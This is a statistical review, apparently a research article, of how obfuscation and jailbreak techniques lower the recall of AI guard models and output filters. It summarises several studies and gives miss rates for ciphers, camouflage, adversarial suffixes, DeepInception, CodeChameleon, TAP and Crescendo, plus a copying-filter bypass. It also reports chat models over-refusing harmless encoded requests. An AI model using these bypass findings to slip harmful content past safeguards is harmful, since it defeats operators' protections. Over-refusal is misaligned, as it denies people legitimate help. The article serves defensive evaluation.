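The choice between the exact and mid-*p* tests can change a study's conclusion. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often chat models refuse encoded requests. Between two stages of one model's training, its verdict changed on five of 100 harmful requests, always in the same direction. The exact test gives *p* = 0.06, and they concluded that the standard measure showed no resolved change. The mid-*p* test on the same five requests gives 0.03, which is significant at the usual 5% level. Their broader argument still holds, because the drop is small beside the other changes they found.

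All of these calculations require the verdict on each item, not just the two totals. Zhang and colleagues saved item-level verdicts for only some of their conditions, so they had to report wider, unpaired intervals for some comparisons even though the comparisons were paired.

### Comparing two detectors doesn't reveal what both miss

An operator without labelled items might run a second detector on the same traffic and count the messages that only the second one flags. This count understates the blind spot. Call the detector in the worked example A, and suppose that detector B catches 170 of the 200 obfuscated prompts, including everything A catches:

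| | B catches | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A catches | 124 | 0 | 124 |
| A misses | 46 | 30 | 76 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The detectors disagree on 46 prompts, but A misses 76. Both detectors miss the other 30, so comparing their flags can't distinguish those prompts from harmless ones. The count of prompts flagged only by B would be closer to 76 if the detectors shared fewer misses, and would reach 76 only if they shared none.

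Treating B's verdicts as the answer key also overestimates A's recall, giving 124/170, or 73%, when the true figure is 62%. If the detectors' misses were unrelated, this estimate would be right on average, because B would miss the same share of A's catches as of A's misses. But detectors trained on similar data probably miss similar things, which makes A look better than it is. In real traffic, B's false alarms would also count as misses by A, and the operator could not separate the two errors.

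Labelled items make it straightforward to compare two detectors. *Confidence bands and hypothesis tests for hit enrichment curves*, a paper on drug screening, notes that recalls measured on the same positive items are fully paired, so McNemar's test applies. Here, B catches 46 prompts that A misses, and A catches none that B misses, so the McNemar statistic is 46.

### The benign arm

A detector could score well on encoded harmful prompts by flagging everything that looks encoded. The fifth step tests for this by putting harmless items through the same transform, which makes up the benign arm. Suppose the detector in the worked example flags 10 of 200 harmless prompts in plain form. After the transform, it might do either of the following:

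| | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain form | 90% | 5% | 85 points |
| Obfuscated, first case | 62% | 6% | 56 points |
| Obfuscated, second case | 62% | 60% | 2 points |

The detector gap is 28 points in both cases. In the first, the detector has lost recall but still distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones. In the second, its verdict on an encoded prompt is almost unrelated to whether the prompt is harmful.

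Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in chat models. They measured refusals by the models themselves, not verdicts by a separate detector, but the design is the same. They took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, and sent both in plain text and in look-alike letters:

| Model | Harmful refused, plain | Harmless refused, plain | Harmful refused, look-alikes | Harmless refused, look-alikes |
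|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones once they were encoded, but a test with only harmful requests would have made it look like the safest of the four models. Mistral refused far more harmful requests when they were disguised with look-alike letters, so its gap is negative, at −53 points. Without harmless requests for comparison, that result would suggest that the disguise had made the model safer.

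These figures cover only one disguise and four small models. Llama could not separate harmful requests from harmless ones at all under that disguise, but when the requests were written in Unicode mathematical bold letters, it refused 59% of the harmful ones and 41% of the harmless ones. Some of the effect also came from the instructions wrapped around the encoded text, so a test needs separate controls for those instructions and for changes in text length.

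Few studies include a benign arm, meaning a set of obfuscated harmless prompts, although adding one takes little work. Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform prompts and two benchmarks of needless refusals. They report that two of these came close to measuring refusals of transformed harmless prompts, but that neither literature covers this combination. They add that developers of defences make the same omission when they measure false positives only on plain harmless prompts.

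Harmless items need to cover the same topics as the harmful ones. If every harmful item is about weapons and every harmless one is about cooking, a detector can do well by recognising the subject alone.

### Several transforms at once

Most tests include more than one transform, and there are two common ways to combine the results. Average recall is the mean of the recalls under each transform. Worst-case recall is the share of items that the detector catches under every transform:

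Average recall = (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … + *R*ₖ) / *k*

Worst-case recall = (items caught under all *k* transforms) / (all items)

Suppose recall is 62%, 80% and 86% under three transforms. The average is 76%, but worst-case recall could be anywhere from 28% to 62%. It is 62% if the items missed under the second and third transforms were all missed under the first as well. If no item is missed twice, the misses add up to 38 + 20 + 14 = 72% of the items, and only 28% are caught every time. The tester again needs the verdict on each item to calculate the actual figure.

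Worst-case recall measures detection against an attacker who can try every transform on a message and needs only one to work. Average recall measures it against someone who picks a transform at random. An estimate for real traffic would weight each transform by how often people use it. Papers may also use "worst-case" for recall under the hardest single transform, which is a different figure (62% here).

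Adding transforms can only lower worst-case recall or leave it unchanged, so a tester who tries 50 transforms will tend to report a lower figure than one who tries five. Random variation also lowers worst-case recall. A detector that misses 5% of items at random under each of 20 transforms would catch only 36% of items all 20 times (0.95²⁰), even if the transforms themselves had no effect.

A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same text, so it helps to run each text several times and average the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error of a paired comparison on a 164-problem coding test at about 4 points, or 1–2 points when the answers are averaged over repeated runs.

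### Held-out transforms

A detector trained on ROT13 will probably do well on a ROT13 test, but that result is weak evidence of how it will handle a cipher that was not in its training data. A held-out transform is one that the tester uses but that was not used to train or tune the detector. Without one, a small gap may only show that the developer and the tester chose the same transforms.

*MTTM* reports that one toxicity model missed only 0–5.9% of altered texts after retraining on texts altered with the same eleven transforms. That is a large improvement, but it doesn't show how the model would handle a transform it wasn't trained on.

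A held-out transform is a better test when its whole family, such as translation, is missing from the detector's training data. ROT5 is a weaker test for a detector trained on ROT13, because both shift letters in the same way. Outsiders usually don't know what a commercial detector was trained on, so they can't be sure that any transform is held out.

The items should also be new to the detector. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a report on a guard model for prompt attacks, gives a recall of 80.6% on one public attack set. Recall was 99.6% on a category that overlapped with the model's training data. Excluding that category lowered overall recall only slightly, to 78.4%, but it also removed a whole type of attack from the test. On a set of Russian prompt injections, recall was 99.9%, but the report says this figure should not count as an independent estimate because the model had seen part of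 the set.

### Ten copies of one prompt are not ten prompts

If a tester applies ten transforms to each of 200 prompts, the detector returns 2,000 verdicts. These carry much less information than verdicts on 2,000 unrelated prompts, because all ten versions of a prompt may be easy to catch if it mentions a well-known poison, or hard to catch if it is subtle. Statisticians call each group of related results a cluster.

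For clusters of equal size, the sampling variance of the average grows by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of variants per prompt and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on variants of the same prompt. With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5. The 2,000 verdicts carry about as much information as 364 independent ones, and an interval that ignores the clusters is less than half as wide as it should be. *evalci* (2026), a paper on a statistics library, reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times the usual ones when the same items are sampled repeatedly. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for data that are both paired and clustered.

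A cluster bootstrap handles the problem without a formula. A program draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and includes every variant of each prompt it draws. It calculates the gap on this new set, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the resulting gaps is the 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions this way because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. The basic form of McNemar's test also assumes independent pairs, so a tester should apply it to one transform at a time.

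### SinoGlyphBench

*SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies most of these ideas to Chinese text. In the study, 12 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged texts from three existing Chinese toxicity datasets. Each text has one of four labels. "Hostile" (attacks on a group) and "abusive" (other attacks) count as harmful, while "benign" and "context-dependent" do not.

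The benchmark uses two transforms, which both rely on many Chinese characters being made of smaller parts. Decomposition writes the parts separately, so 加 ("add") becomes 力口. Cross-script substitution replaces parts with look-alikes from other scripts, so 加 becomes the Japanese letters カロ.

Each text appears in four versions. In an English analogy where "cat" decides the label of "feed the cat", the versions would be the original, "feed the c47" (only the deciding word changed), "f33d 7h3 cat" (only the rest changed) and "f33d 7h3 c47" (both changed). Wang and colleagues call the deciding words semantic anchors. They compared each altered version with its original under the same model, instructions and format (text or a picture of the text). This produced 176,916 paired evaluations from 980 source texts, or about 180 per text, so they resampled whole source texts to calculate their intervals.

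To check that the altered characters were still readable, two annotators tried to recover the original of each of 572 characters without any context. They were right 99.13% of the time. The reported success rates were 100% for cross-script characters and 99.08% for decomposed ones, which implies that only about 30 of the 572 were cross-script. There is therefore less evidence that people can read the cross-script characters, which were the harder type for the models. Recovering single characters is also a narrower task than reading a whole altered sentence and judging it harmful.

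The labels are a weaker point. Two annotators independently labelled all 980 texts, and their Cohen's kappa was 0.333, on a scale where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team later reviewed and reconciled the disagreements, but many of the texts are evidently debatable. Because the texts are paired, a doubtful label applies to both versions, but the models' absolute recall still isn't meaningful if people disagree about which texts are harmful.

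Overall, obfuscation raised the share of harmful texts that the models missed by 6.1 points (95% interval 4.9 to 7.3), which is the detector gap. It also raised the false positive rate by 4.7 points, which a test with only harmful texts would not have shown.

The location of the change made a large difference:

| What was altered | Fall in four-label accuracy | Originally correct verdicts that stayed correct |
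|---|---|---|
| Surrounding text only | 2.1 points | 81.6% |
| Deciding words only | 4.4 points | 77.3% |
| Both | 8.5 points | 68.3% |

Altering all of the text raised misses on harmful texts by 12.5 points. The overall increase of 6.1 points weights the three kinds of change equally, so the other two must average about 2.9 points. The 6.1 figure includes many texts whose harmful words were perfectly legible, so the 12.5 figure is more relevant to fully disguised posts.

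The deciding words matter more even after accounting for how much text was altered. Wang and colleagues tested this on a stricter set of 157 texts, each with equal numbers of changeable characters in the deciding words and the rest. When they adjusted for the share of characters changed, the difference in accuracy fell only from 2.0 points to 1.8.

Their summary also reports that the models lost 24.3% of their originally correct verdicts, which sounds much worse than a gap of 6.1 points. One reason is that the 24.3% counts all four labels, so changing "hostile" to "abusive" is a loss even though both are harmful. The other is that it leaves out verdicts that went from wrong to right. The results for each label imply that the models were right on about 50% of the originals. Losing 24.3% of those would cut accuracy by 12 points, but accuracy fell by only 5, so the models must have got about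 7% of the texts right only after they were altered. In the worked example, the equivalent cell held four of the 200 prompts.

So many verdicts changing in the "wrong" direction suggests that many were unstable to begin with. Running the unaltered originals twice would show how many verdicts change even when the content is the same. The team used the models' least random setting where possible, which reduces these changes but may not eliminate them.

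The "original" texts are the posts before the benchmark applied its own transforms, and some already contained disguises, such as a harmless word that sounds like an insult. The gap between undisguised and obfuscated text is therefore probably larger than the measured gap.

On the stricter set, when cross-script substitution altered the whole text, Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 91.5% of its correct verdicts, GPT-5.5 kept 66.7%, and Intern-S1-Pro kept 43.3%. Warning the models that text might be disguised raised GPT-5.5's figure to 76.8%, but the average gain on text across all the models and both transforms was only 1.0 to 1.4 points. Showing the text as an image helped slightly with cross-script substitution and hurt with decomposition.

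With differences this large, the average depends on the choice of models as well as the choice of texts. Resampling the source texts gives an interval of 74.0% to 77.4% for the share of correct verdicts retained. Resampling the 12 models instead widens the interval to 71.0% to 81.9%.

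## How large are the gaps measured on prompts and user posts?

Some guard models that read prompts have lost far more recall to obfuscation than the 6.1 points that Wang and colleagues measured in *SinoGlyphBench*. Published losses range from 0 to 100 points. Much of that spread comes from how researchers built their tests, so the figures mean little without the details of each test.

### Fifteen detectors and 100 harmful prompts

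Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, tested 13 guard models at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They also ran Mistral-7B, a general-purpose model, as a judge under two sets of instructions, for a total of 15 detectors. They used 100 harmful English prompts from SimpleSafetyTests, a public set of blatantly unsafe requests, and 100 harmless prompts as a control.

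They used four kinds of transform: typos, camouflage, ciphers and euphemisms. For typos and camouflage, a program picked out the keywords in each prompt and altered only those. Each typo transform made one error per keyword, such as typing a letter from a neighbouring key or swapping two letters. Camouflage meant removing the vowels, putting full stops or spaces between letters, splitting words in two, swapping syllables, or using leetspeak. The ciphers (ROT13, Morse code, and replacing each letter with a Unicode number) changed the entire prompt. They wrote a euphemistic version of each harmful prompt by hand, because automatic methods often changed the meaning.

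Here is the share of harmful prompts that six of the detectors missed:

| Detector | Plain | Typos, worst of 5 | Camouflage, worst of 6 | Ciphers, worst of 3 | Euphemism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 1% | 20% | 32% | 100% | 32% |
| Llama Guard Defensive (NVIDIA) | 0% | 24% | 30% | 50% | 21% |
| MD-Judge (academic) | 3% | 47% | 64% | 100% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B with MD-Judge's instructions | 2% | 36% | 57% | 100% | 36% |
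| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 28% | 48% | 64% | 100% | 49% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B (IBM) | 1% | 5% | 4% | 100% | 6% |

"Worst of 5" is one minus worst-case recall across the five kinds of typo.

Llama Guard 3 8B matters most in practice because it accounted for more than half of guard-model downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face by February 2025. Its miss rate rose from 1% to 20% with typos and to 32% with camouflage. (The paper's text gives 30%, but that is the table's figure for Llama Guard Defensive, in the next column.) With only 100 pairs, the 95% interval for the 19-point typo gap runs from about 11 to 27 points.

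Those are worst-case figures. The average miss rate is only 9% across the five kinds of typo, and the same across the six kinds of camouflage. Someone who picks one spelling trick at random gains about 8 points against Llama Guard 3 8B, while someone who can try all six kinds of camouflage gains 31.

Euphemism looks worse than camouflage once the number of versions tried per prompt is considered. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 32% of the prompts under either method, but each prompt had only one euphemistic version. The most damaging single spelling change, removing the vowels, made it miss 22%. Euphemism also caused more misses than any single spelling change for ten of the other 14 detectors. This is a problem for operators because they can't reverse a paraphrase with software.

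The 11 detectors other than IBM's four Granite Guardian models had gaps of 19 to 44 points for typos, 30 to 61 for camouflage and 21 to 42 for euphemism. MD-Judge and ShieldGemma 9B both missed 64% of camouflaged prompts, but MD-Judge's gap was 61 points and ShieldGemma's was 36, because ShieldGemma missed 28% of prompts in plain English.

Twelve of the 15 detectors missed every prompt when the attacker could choose among the three ciphers. Granite Guardian 3 2B missed 43%, Llama Guard Defensive missed 50%, and Llama Guard 3 1B missed 89%. These lower miss rates are weak evidence that the three detectors recognized harmful content, because each also flagged at least 94% of the harmless prompts in Morse code and every harmless prompt in Unicode numbers.

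Bassani and Sanchez concluded that guard models can't understand ciphered requests. That may be slightly too strong for ROT13, where Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 26% of the harmful prompts and only 3% of the harmless ones. With Unicode numbers, it flagged harmless prompts more often than harmful ones (48% versus 29%). *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports that a small prompt classifier caught only 7 of 100 harmful prompts in Base64, but all 100 when software cleaned and decoded them first.

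Bassani and Sanchez say that most language models can understand prompts altered in these ways, but they don't report checking whether people can read them. Removing the vowels from keywords may sometimes make a prompt hard to understand. The harmful prompts were also unusually blatant, and Bassani and Sanchez warn against treating a good score on them as evidence of general robustness.

### Why Granite Guardian looks robust

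The Granite Guardian models missed at most 7% of harmful prompts under any typo or camouflage, even with the attacker choosing. A test with only harmful prompts would have made them the clear winners. The harmless prompts give a different picture, shown here for Granite Guardian 3.1 8B:

| Form of the prompt | Harmful flagged | Harmless flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 99% | 1% | 98 points |
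| Spaces between letters | 99% | 0% | 99 points |
| Words split in two | 99% | 2% | 97 points |
| One wrong key per keyword | 99% | 27% | 72 points |
| Vowels removed | 100% | 49% | 51 points |
| Syllables swapped | 97% | 55% | 42 points |
| Leetspeak | 100% | 92% | 8 points |
| ROT13 | 79% | 74% | 5 points |
| Unicode numbers | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

This model flagged nearly all leetspeak prompts, harmful or harmless. Llama Guard 3 8B had lower recall but was far better at telling the two apart, flagging 90% of the harmful leetspeak prompts and 21% of the harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues found that chat models also refused harmful and harmless encoded requests alike.

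Bassani and Sanchez infer that the Granite models learned to treat camouflaged keywords as unsafe whatever the prompt asks for. That fits the leetspeak result, but not the results for prompts with spaces between the letters or words split in two. On those, the Granite 3.1 8B model separated harmful from harmless prompts as well as it did in plain English.

Its 6% miss rate on euphemisms is harder to interpret. Euphemistic prompts are written in ordinary English, so the model can't have flagged them for odd spelling and may have recognised the harmful requests. But the control set had no harmless euphemistic prompts, so we don't know whether the model would also flag innocent prompts that are merely vague.

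False alarms on typos matter more than those on Morse code, because ordinary users mistype. Granite Guardian 3 2B flagged between 40% and 62% of harmless prompts with typos, depending on the kind of typo. Few people misspell every keyword, so the rate in real traffic would be lower. Newer guards still have this problem. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports false alarms on 1.6% of clean harmless Russian requests and 13.9% of altered ones. The same guard missed 30.7% of harmful requests after an informal rewrite.

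### Adding text to a plain request

An attacker can also leave the request in plain writing and add text to it. This isn't a transform in the sense used here, but papers often report the two kinds of attack together, and the results are usually worse for added text.

Bassani and Sanchez used an automatic search to find meaningless tokens that changed a detector's verdict when added to the end of a prompt. With one added token, the 15 detectors missed 44.5% of the harmful prompts on average. With four, every detector missed at least 81%.

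Bassani and Sanchez also tried DeepInception, a published template that places a request inside nested fictional scenes. The Granite models missed at most 2% of the harmful prompts in it. When the researchers reworded the template but kept its logic, the same models missed between 29% and 98%, with the attacker choosing the scene. The models had also flagged most or all of the harmless requests in several scenes of the original template. They had probably learned to recognise its wording, perhaps from their training data. A test with only the published version would not have revealed this weakness, which is a good argument for including held-out variants.

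Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *GuardSet-X*, ran a larger test of added text. Their benchmark has more than 100,000 safe and unsafe items, which language models generated from the written policies of companies, regulators and professional bodies. For the attack test, they took five strong detectors and kept only the unsafe items that all five flagged in plain form. They then used automatic search to refine added text that distracts a detector or tries to redirect it. The detectors missed these shares of the items:

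| Detector | Missed after the attack |
|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% |
| LLM Guard (GPT-4o as a judge) | 64.5% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% |
| MD-Judge 2 | 77.6% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% |

These are shares of items that the detectors had already caught, so they don't give the loss on the full benchmark. Items that all five detectors catch are probably more obvious than the rest, and Kang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded less often on severe risks. Attacks might therefore succeed more often on subtler items that a detector catches in plain form, but detectors catch fewer subtle items in plain form, so there is less recall to lose.

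Kang and colleagues give no results for harmless items with the same added text. WildGuard's low figure is encouraging, but it could partly reflect a tendency to flag anything that looks like an attack.

### Qwen3Guard's fall on new prompts

Richard Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports one of the larger gaps in this literature. He tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones of his own. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly, the best result of any guard, but only 33.8% of the new ones.

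The new prompts are different requests from the public ones, not obfuscated copies of them, so this 57-point fall is not a detector gap. Many of the new prompts use a business or research setting to make a harmful aim look legitimate.

The two sets also contain different shares of harmless prompts, and Young compares accuracy, which counts harmful and harmless prompts together. By his totals, 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A guard that never flagged anything would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, even though it missed every harmful prompt in both.

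Young also gives each guard's overall accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, which is enough to estimate recall on each set:

| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 29% |
| WildGuard | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 37% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

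These estimates assume that each guard correctly passed all ten harmless new prompts, which gives the largest possible fall in recall. Llama Guard 3 8B's accuracy fell by 26 points but its recall fell by at most 3, so nearly all of its apparent weakness on new prompts comes from the mix of harmful and harmless labels. Qwen3Guard did get worse at catching harmful prompts, since its recall fell by about 53 points even if we assume it wrongly flagged all ten harmless ones.

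Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have overfitted to public benchmarks or trained on the test prompts, though he accepts that he can't prove the second. Both are plausible, but the new prompts may also be harder, and Young acknowledges that he may have favoured styles of attack he expected to work. Some labels are also debatable. One new prompt that guards failed to catch asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, a question many operators would want their chatbot to answer. Annotators agreed closely on the labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.89), but this only shows that they applied the same standard. Writing a blunt version of each new harmful prompt and running both versions would show how much of the fall comes from the framing.

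Young singles out Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B for the best generalisation because its accuracy fell by only 6.5 points. Overall, it classified 49.9% of harmful prompts correctly and passed 12.5% as safe, so the remaining 38% or so apparently got no usable verdict. A guard that often gives no usable verdict on both sets can show a small fall in accuracy without generalising well.

### Disguised posts in Chinese

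Research on user posts has concentrated on Chinese, where many characters share a pronunciation and users routinely swap them to get past filters. The main matched test of this, *ToxiCloakCN* (2024), is now dated, since its strongest model was GPT-4o. Xiao, Hu and colleagues took 2,293 offensive and 2,289 inoffensive posts and made two altered copies of each, one with sound-alike characters and one with emoji. They aimed to change 30% of the characters, because higher rates made the posts hard to understand.

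They report macro F1 instead of recall. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro F1 averages the F1 for offensive posts and the F1 for inoffensive ones. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.796 on the original posts to 0.727 with sound-alikes and 0.754 with emoji. The losses are modest, but a lower macro F1 can come from missed insults, false alarms or both, so we can't calculate the detector gap from it.

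The losses also depended on the language of the instructions, which was Chinese for the figures above. With English instructions, GPT-4o's loss on emoji was 0.143 instead of 0.042. A researcher who tested instructions in only one language could have reported either figure as the effect of emoji.

One result in *ToxiCloakCN* looks wrong. The macro F1 of a simple word list reportedly fell from 0.300 to 0.003 when posts used sound-alike characters. Even a list that matched nothing would score about 0.33 on a balanced set, because it would get every inoffensive post right. A macro F1 of 0.003 would require nearly every verdict to be wrong. The figure may be the F1 for offensive posts alone. Sound-alikes quite plausibly defeat a word list, but this number isn't good evidence of how badly.

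Xiao and colleagues replaced characters by rule, but real users are more inventive. Guo, He and colleagues (2025) therefore collected 500 real comments from RedNote, a Chinese social media platform, for *Lost in Pronunciation*. Every comment replaces words with similar-sounding characters, letters or digits. Half are offensive, and the rest are mostly wordplay or typing errors, so they can be used to measure false alarms. GPT-4o caught 43.6% of the offensive comments and wrongly flagged 2.4% of the others. Qwen2.5-72B had the highest recall, 58.8%, but wrongly flagged 15.2% of the non-offensive comments.

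Those are poor results, but they don't measure a gap, because the comments have no plain versions. Native speakers could turn this into a matched test with little work by writing out the intended wording of each comment.

### Why the figures can't be averaged

The studies differ in almost every respect that affects the result:

| Study | Text | Matched plain copies? | Obfuscated harmless items? | Main result | Main limit |
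|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bassani and Sanchez | English prompts | Yes | Yes, except euphemisms | Gaps of 19–61 points for typos and camouflage, outside the Granite family | 100 blatant prompts, attacker picks the worst version |
| Kang and colleagues | Requests, statements and conversations | Yes, with added text | No | 20–93% missed after the attack | Only items that all five detectors caught |
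| Young | English prompts | No | No | Accuracy 6.5–57 points lower on new prompts, no gap measured | Different requests and label mix |
| Xiao and colleagues | Chinese posts | Yes | Yes | GPT-4o's macro F1 down by 0.04–0.07 | 2024 models, no recall |
| Guo and colleagues | Chinese posts | No | Yes | GPT-4o's recall 43.6%, no gap measured | No plain versions |
| Wang and colleagues, *SinoGlyphBench* | Chinese posts | Yes | Yes | Average gap of 6.1 points | Annotators often disagreed on labels |

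The results column mixes percentage points of recall, shares of previously caught items, accuracy and macro F1. Converting them to a common unit would require counts that most of the papers don't give.

Even if every study reported recall, the result would still depend mostly on which harmful items were tested. Llama Guard 3 8B caught 99% of the plain prompts in Bassani and Sanchez's test, but only 7.5% of the unsafe items about code generation in *GuardSet-X*. A detector can't lose more recall than it starts with, so no transform could lower its recall on those items by more than 7.5 points. Averaging that small gap with a large one from SimpleSafetyTests would make the guard look more robust because it had already missed most of the code-generation items in plain text.

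The instructions given to a detector can affect its accuracy as much as obfuscation does. Young ran ShieldGemma 2B on the same prompts with seven instruction templates, and its accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

An average also depends on which transforms the researchers included. Llama Guard 3 8B missed 25% of harmful prompts on average across all 15 altered versions in Bassani and Sanchez's test. Leaving out the three ciphers lowers that average to 11%. Neither figure estimates the guard's miss rate in real traffic, where typos are much more common than Morse code.

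## What has been measured for detectors that read model outputs?

An operator can't use large gaps on prompts to estimate how many harmful answers an output detector would miss. If a user sends a request in Base64 and the model answers in plain English, the output detector receives the same kind of text as it would after a plain request.

An output detector can face at least three different situations, shown here with a harmless request about feeding a cat:

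| Situation | Prompt | Answer | What could cause a new miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised prompt, plain answer | The request in Base64 | Put the bowl on the floor. | Nothing, since the answer is in canonical form |
| Disguised answer | Any | Chg gur objy ba gur sybbe. | The changed form |
| Plain answer with safe-looking wording | Any | Sorry, I can't help with that. Put the bowl on the floor. | The added sentence |

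There is much less evidence on outputs than on prompts. The closest equivalent to Bassani and Sanchez's test of 15 detectors covers four detectors, three writing styles and 50 harmful answers. It does not test typos, look-alike letters, translations or ciphers.

### Plain answers to disguised prompts

Xin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested six filters on both the prompts sent to chat models and the models' answers. They merged five public benchmarks, removed near-duplicates, and kept 417 harmful prompts, each paired with a harmless prompt on the same topic. They then ran published jailbreak techniques against seven chat models and recorded whether each filter flagged the prompt, the answer or both. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

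Here are the results for three of the filters and four of the techniques, with GPT-4o as the target. CodeChameleon hides an encrypted request inside a coding task. TAP uses a language model to revise the prompt repeatedly, and Crescendo builds up to the request over several turns. DeepInception is the template of nested fictional scenes that Bassani and Sanchez also used.

| Technique | Answers judged harmful | OpenAI moderation, prompts / answers flagged | Llama Guard, prompts / answers flagged | o3 as a judge, prompts / answers flagged |
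|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 71% | 10% / 59% | 39% / 85% | 97% / 95% |
| TAP | 41% | 64% / 9% | 63% / 21% | 97% / 58% |
| Crescendo | 43% | 76% / 10% | 95% / 11% | 98% / 39% |
| DeepInception | 5% | 73% / 5% | 88% / 4% | 99% / 77% |

CodeChameleon is the only one of the four that encrypts the request. OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 77% of the harmful prompts in plain form and 10% in CodeChameleon's form, while Llama Guard's rate fell from 96% to 39%. The technique also adds a coding task, so the encryption may not account for all of either drop. Both filters flagged more of the answers than of the encrypted prompts, 59% for OpenAI's filter and 85% for Llama Guard. An operator who knew only the prompt figures would expect nearly all of these attacks to get past OpenAI's filter.

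Checking prompts as well as answers did not measurably improve detection by OpenAI's filter. The filter left 41% of the answers unflagged, and 41% of the attempts got past both checks, so nearly every prompt it flagged led to an answer it would have flagged anyway.

The percentages for answers are shares of all 417 attempts, including those that GPT-4o refused, so they aren't recall. Llama Guard flagged only 4% of the answers to DeepInception, but GPT-4 judged only 5% of them harmful, so there was little to catch. The table does give an upper limit on recall: if 43% of the answers to Crescendo were harmful and Llama Guard flagged 11% of all answers, it caught at most 11/43, or 26%, of the harmful ones. For OpenAI's filter, the limit is 23% on Crescendo and 22% on TAP. Actual recall could be lower, since some flagged answers may have been harmless.

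Xin and colleagues write that with Crescendo "the final harmful output remains detectable", but their own figures support this for o3 at best. The other filters in the study caught these attacks mostly from the prompts. The ceilings depend on GPT-4's judgments, which may contain errors, but 26% is a poor result unless there are many errors.

### "At least one filter" is not one filter

The study's main finding is that nearly every technique tested can be detected by at least one of six filters. This is a useful correction to papers that report high success rates against a chat model without filters, since commercial products usually have them. But the finding is about techniques and combines the results of all six filters, and most operators don't run that many.

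OpenAI's filter alone would have let through harmful answers to at least 12% of the CodeChameleon attempts, because 71% of the answers were harmful and the filter flagged only 59%. GradSafe, a filter that uses a language model's internal gradients, flagged 97% of the harmful prompts in plain form and none of the CodeChameleon prompts. It checks only prompts, so it could not flag the answers either.

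Two filters account for most of the high detection rates. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, flagged nearly every jailbreak prompt, but it also flagged every harmless prompt in plain English, so its detections are not evidence that it recognizes harm. o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, let through at most 9% of the attempts in any combination of technique and target, and wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless plain-English prompts. It took about seven seconds and cost about a cent per sample, while Llama Guard took 0.03 seconds.

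o3's false alarms on answers may be worse. It flagged 77% of GPT-4o's answers to DeepInception prompts, although GPT-4 judged only 5% harmful. GPT-4 may have been too lenient towards dark fiction, or o3 may have flagged anything in that template. Testing harmless requests rewritten with the same techniques would help separate these explanations, but the false-positive rates come from harmless prompts without obfuscation.

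Some of the published figures also contradict each other. Prompt Guard reportedly flagged 99% of the prompts from one technique aimed at GPT-4o, which would let at most 1% through, yet 29% of the attempts reportedly got past it. The rows in the table above are consistent to within rounding, but small differences elsewhere in the results are weak evidence.

The techniques were designed to get past a chat model's own training and did not adapt to the filters. In a smaller test against Mistral-7B, Xin and colleagues changed TAP to stop only when an answer was harmful and passed OpenAI's filter. Its success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without the filter. The average number of rounds rose from 2.0 to 3.4. The researchers conclude that filters make attacks meaningfully harder, but an extra round or two of automated revision seems like fairly little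 additional work, and 28.4% is clearly the wrong number to plan around if attackers can see whether an answer was blocked.

### Filters against copying

The oldest relevant evidence on disguised answers concerns copied text. Language models can memorise parts of their training data, including private details and copyrighted code. An obvious defence is to block any output that matches the training data word for word. In 2022, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot offered an option to block suggestions that shared roughly 150 characters with public code.

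Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested this Copilot option on a famous function from the video game Quake. Copilot correctly stopped when they gave it the function's opening lines. When they gave it the same lines with French variable names, it completed the function with French names. A programmer would recognise the result as the same algorithm, but its characters no longer matched the original.

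GitHub's exact method wasn't public, so the researchers built a stricter filter of their own. Before the model adds each token, a program checks whether that token would complete a sequence of several tokens that appears in the training data. If it would, the program blocks the token and the model has to use another. The list of forbidden sequences is stored in a Bloom filter, a compressed data structure that sometimes matches an unlisted sequence by mistake but never misses a listed one. The filter therefore has 100% recall by design for exact copies of listed text.

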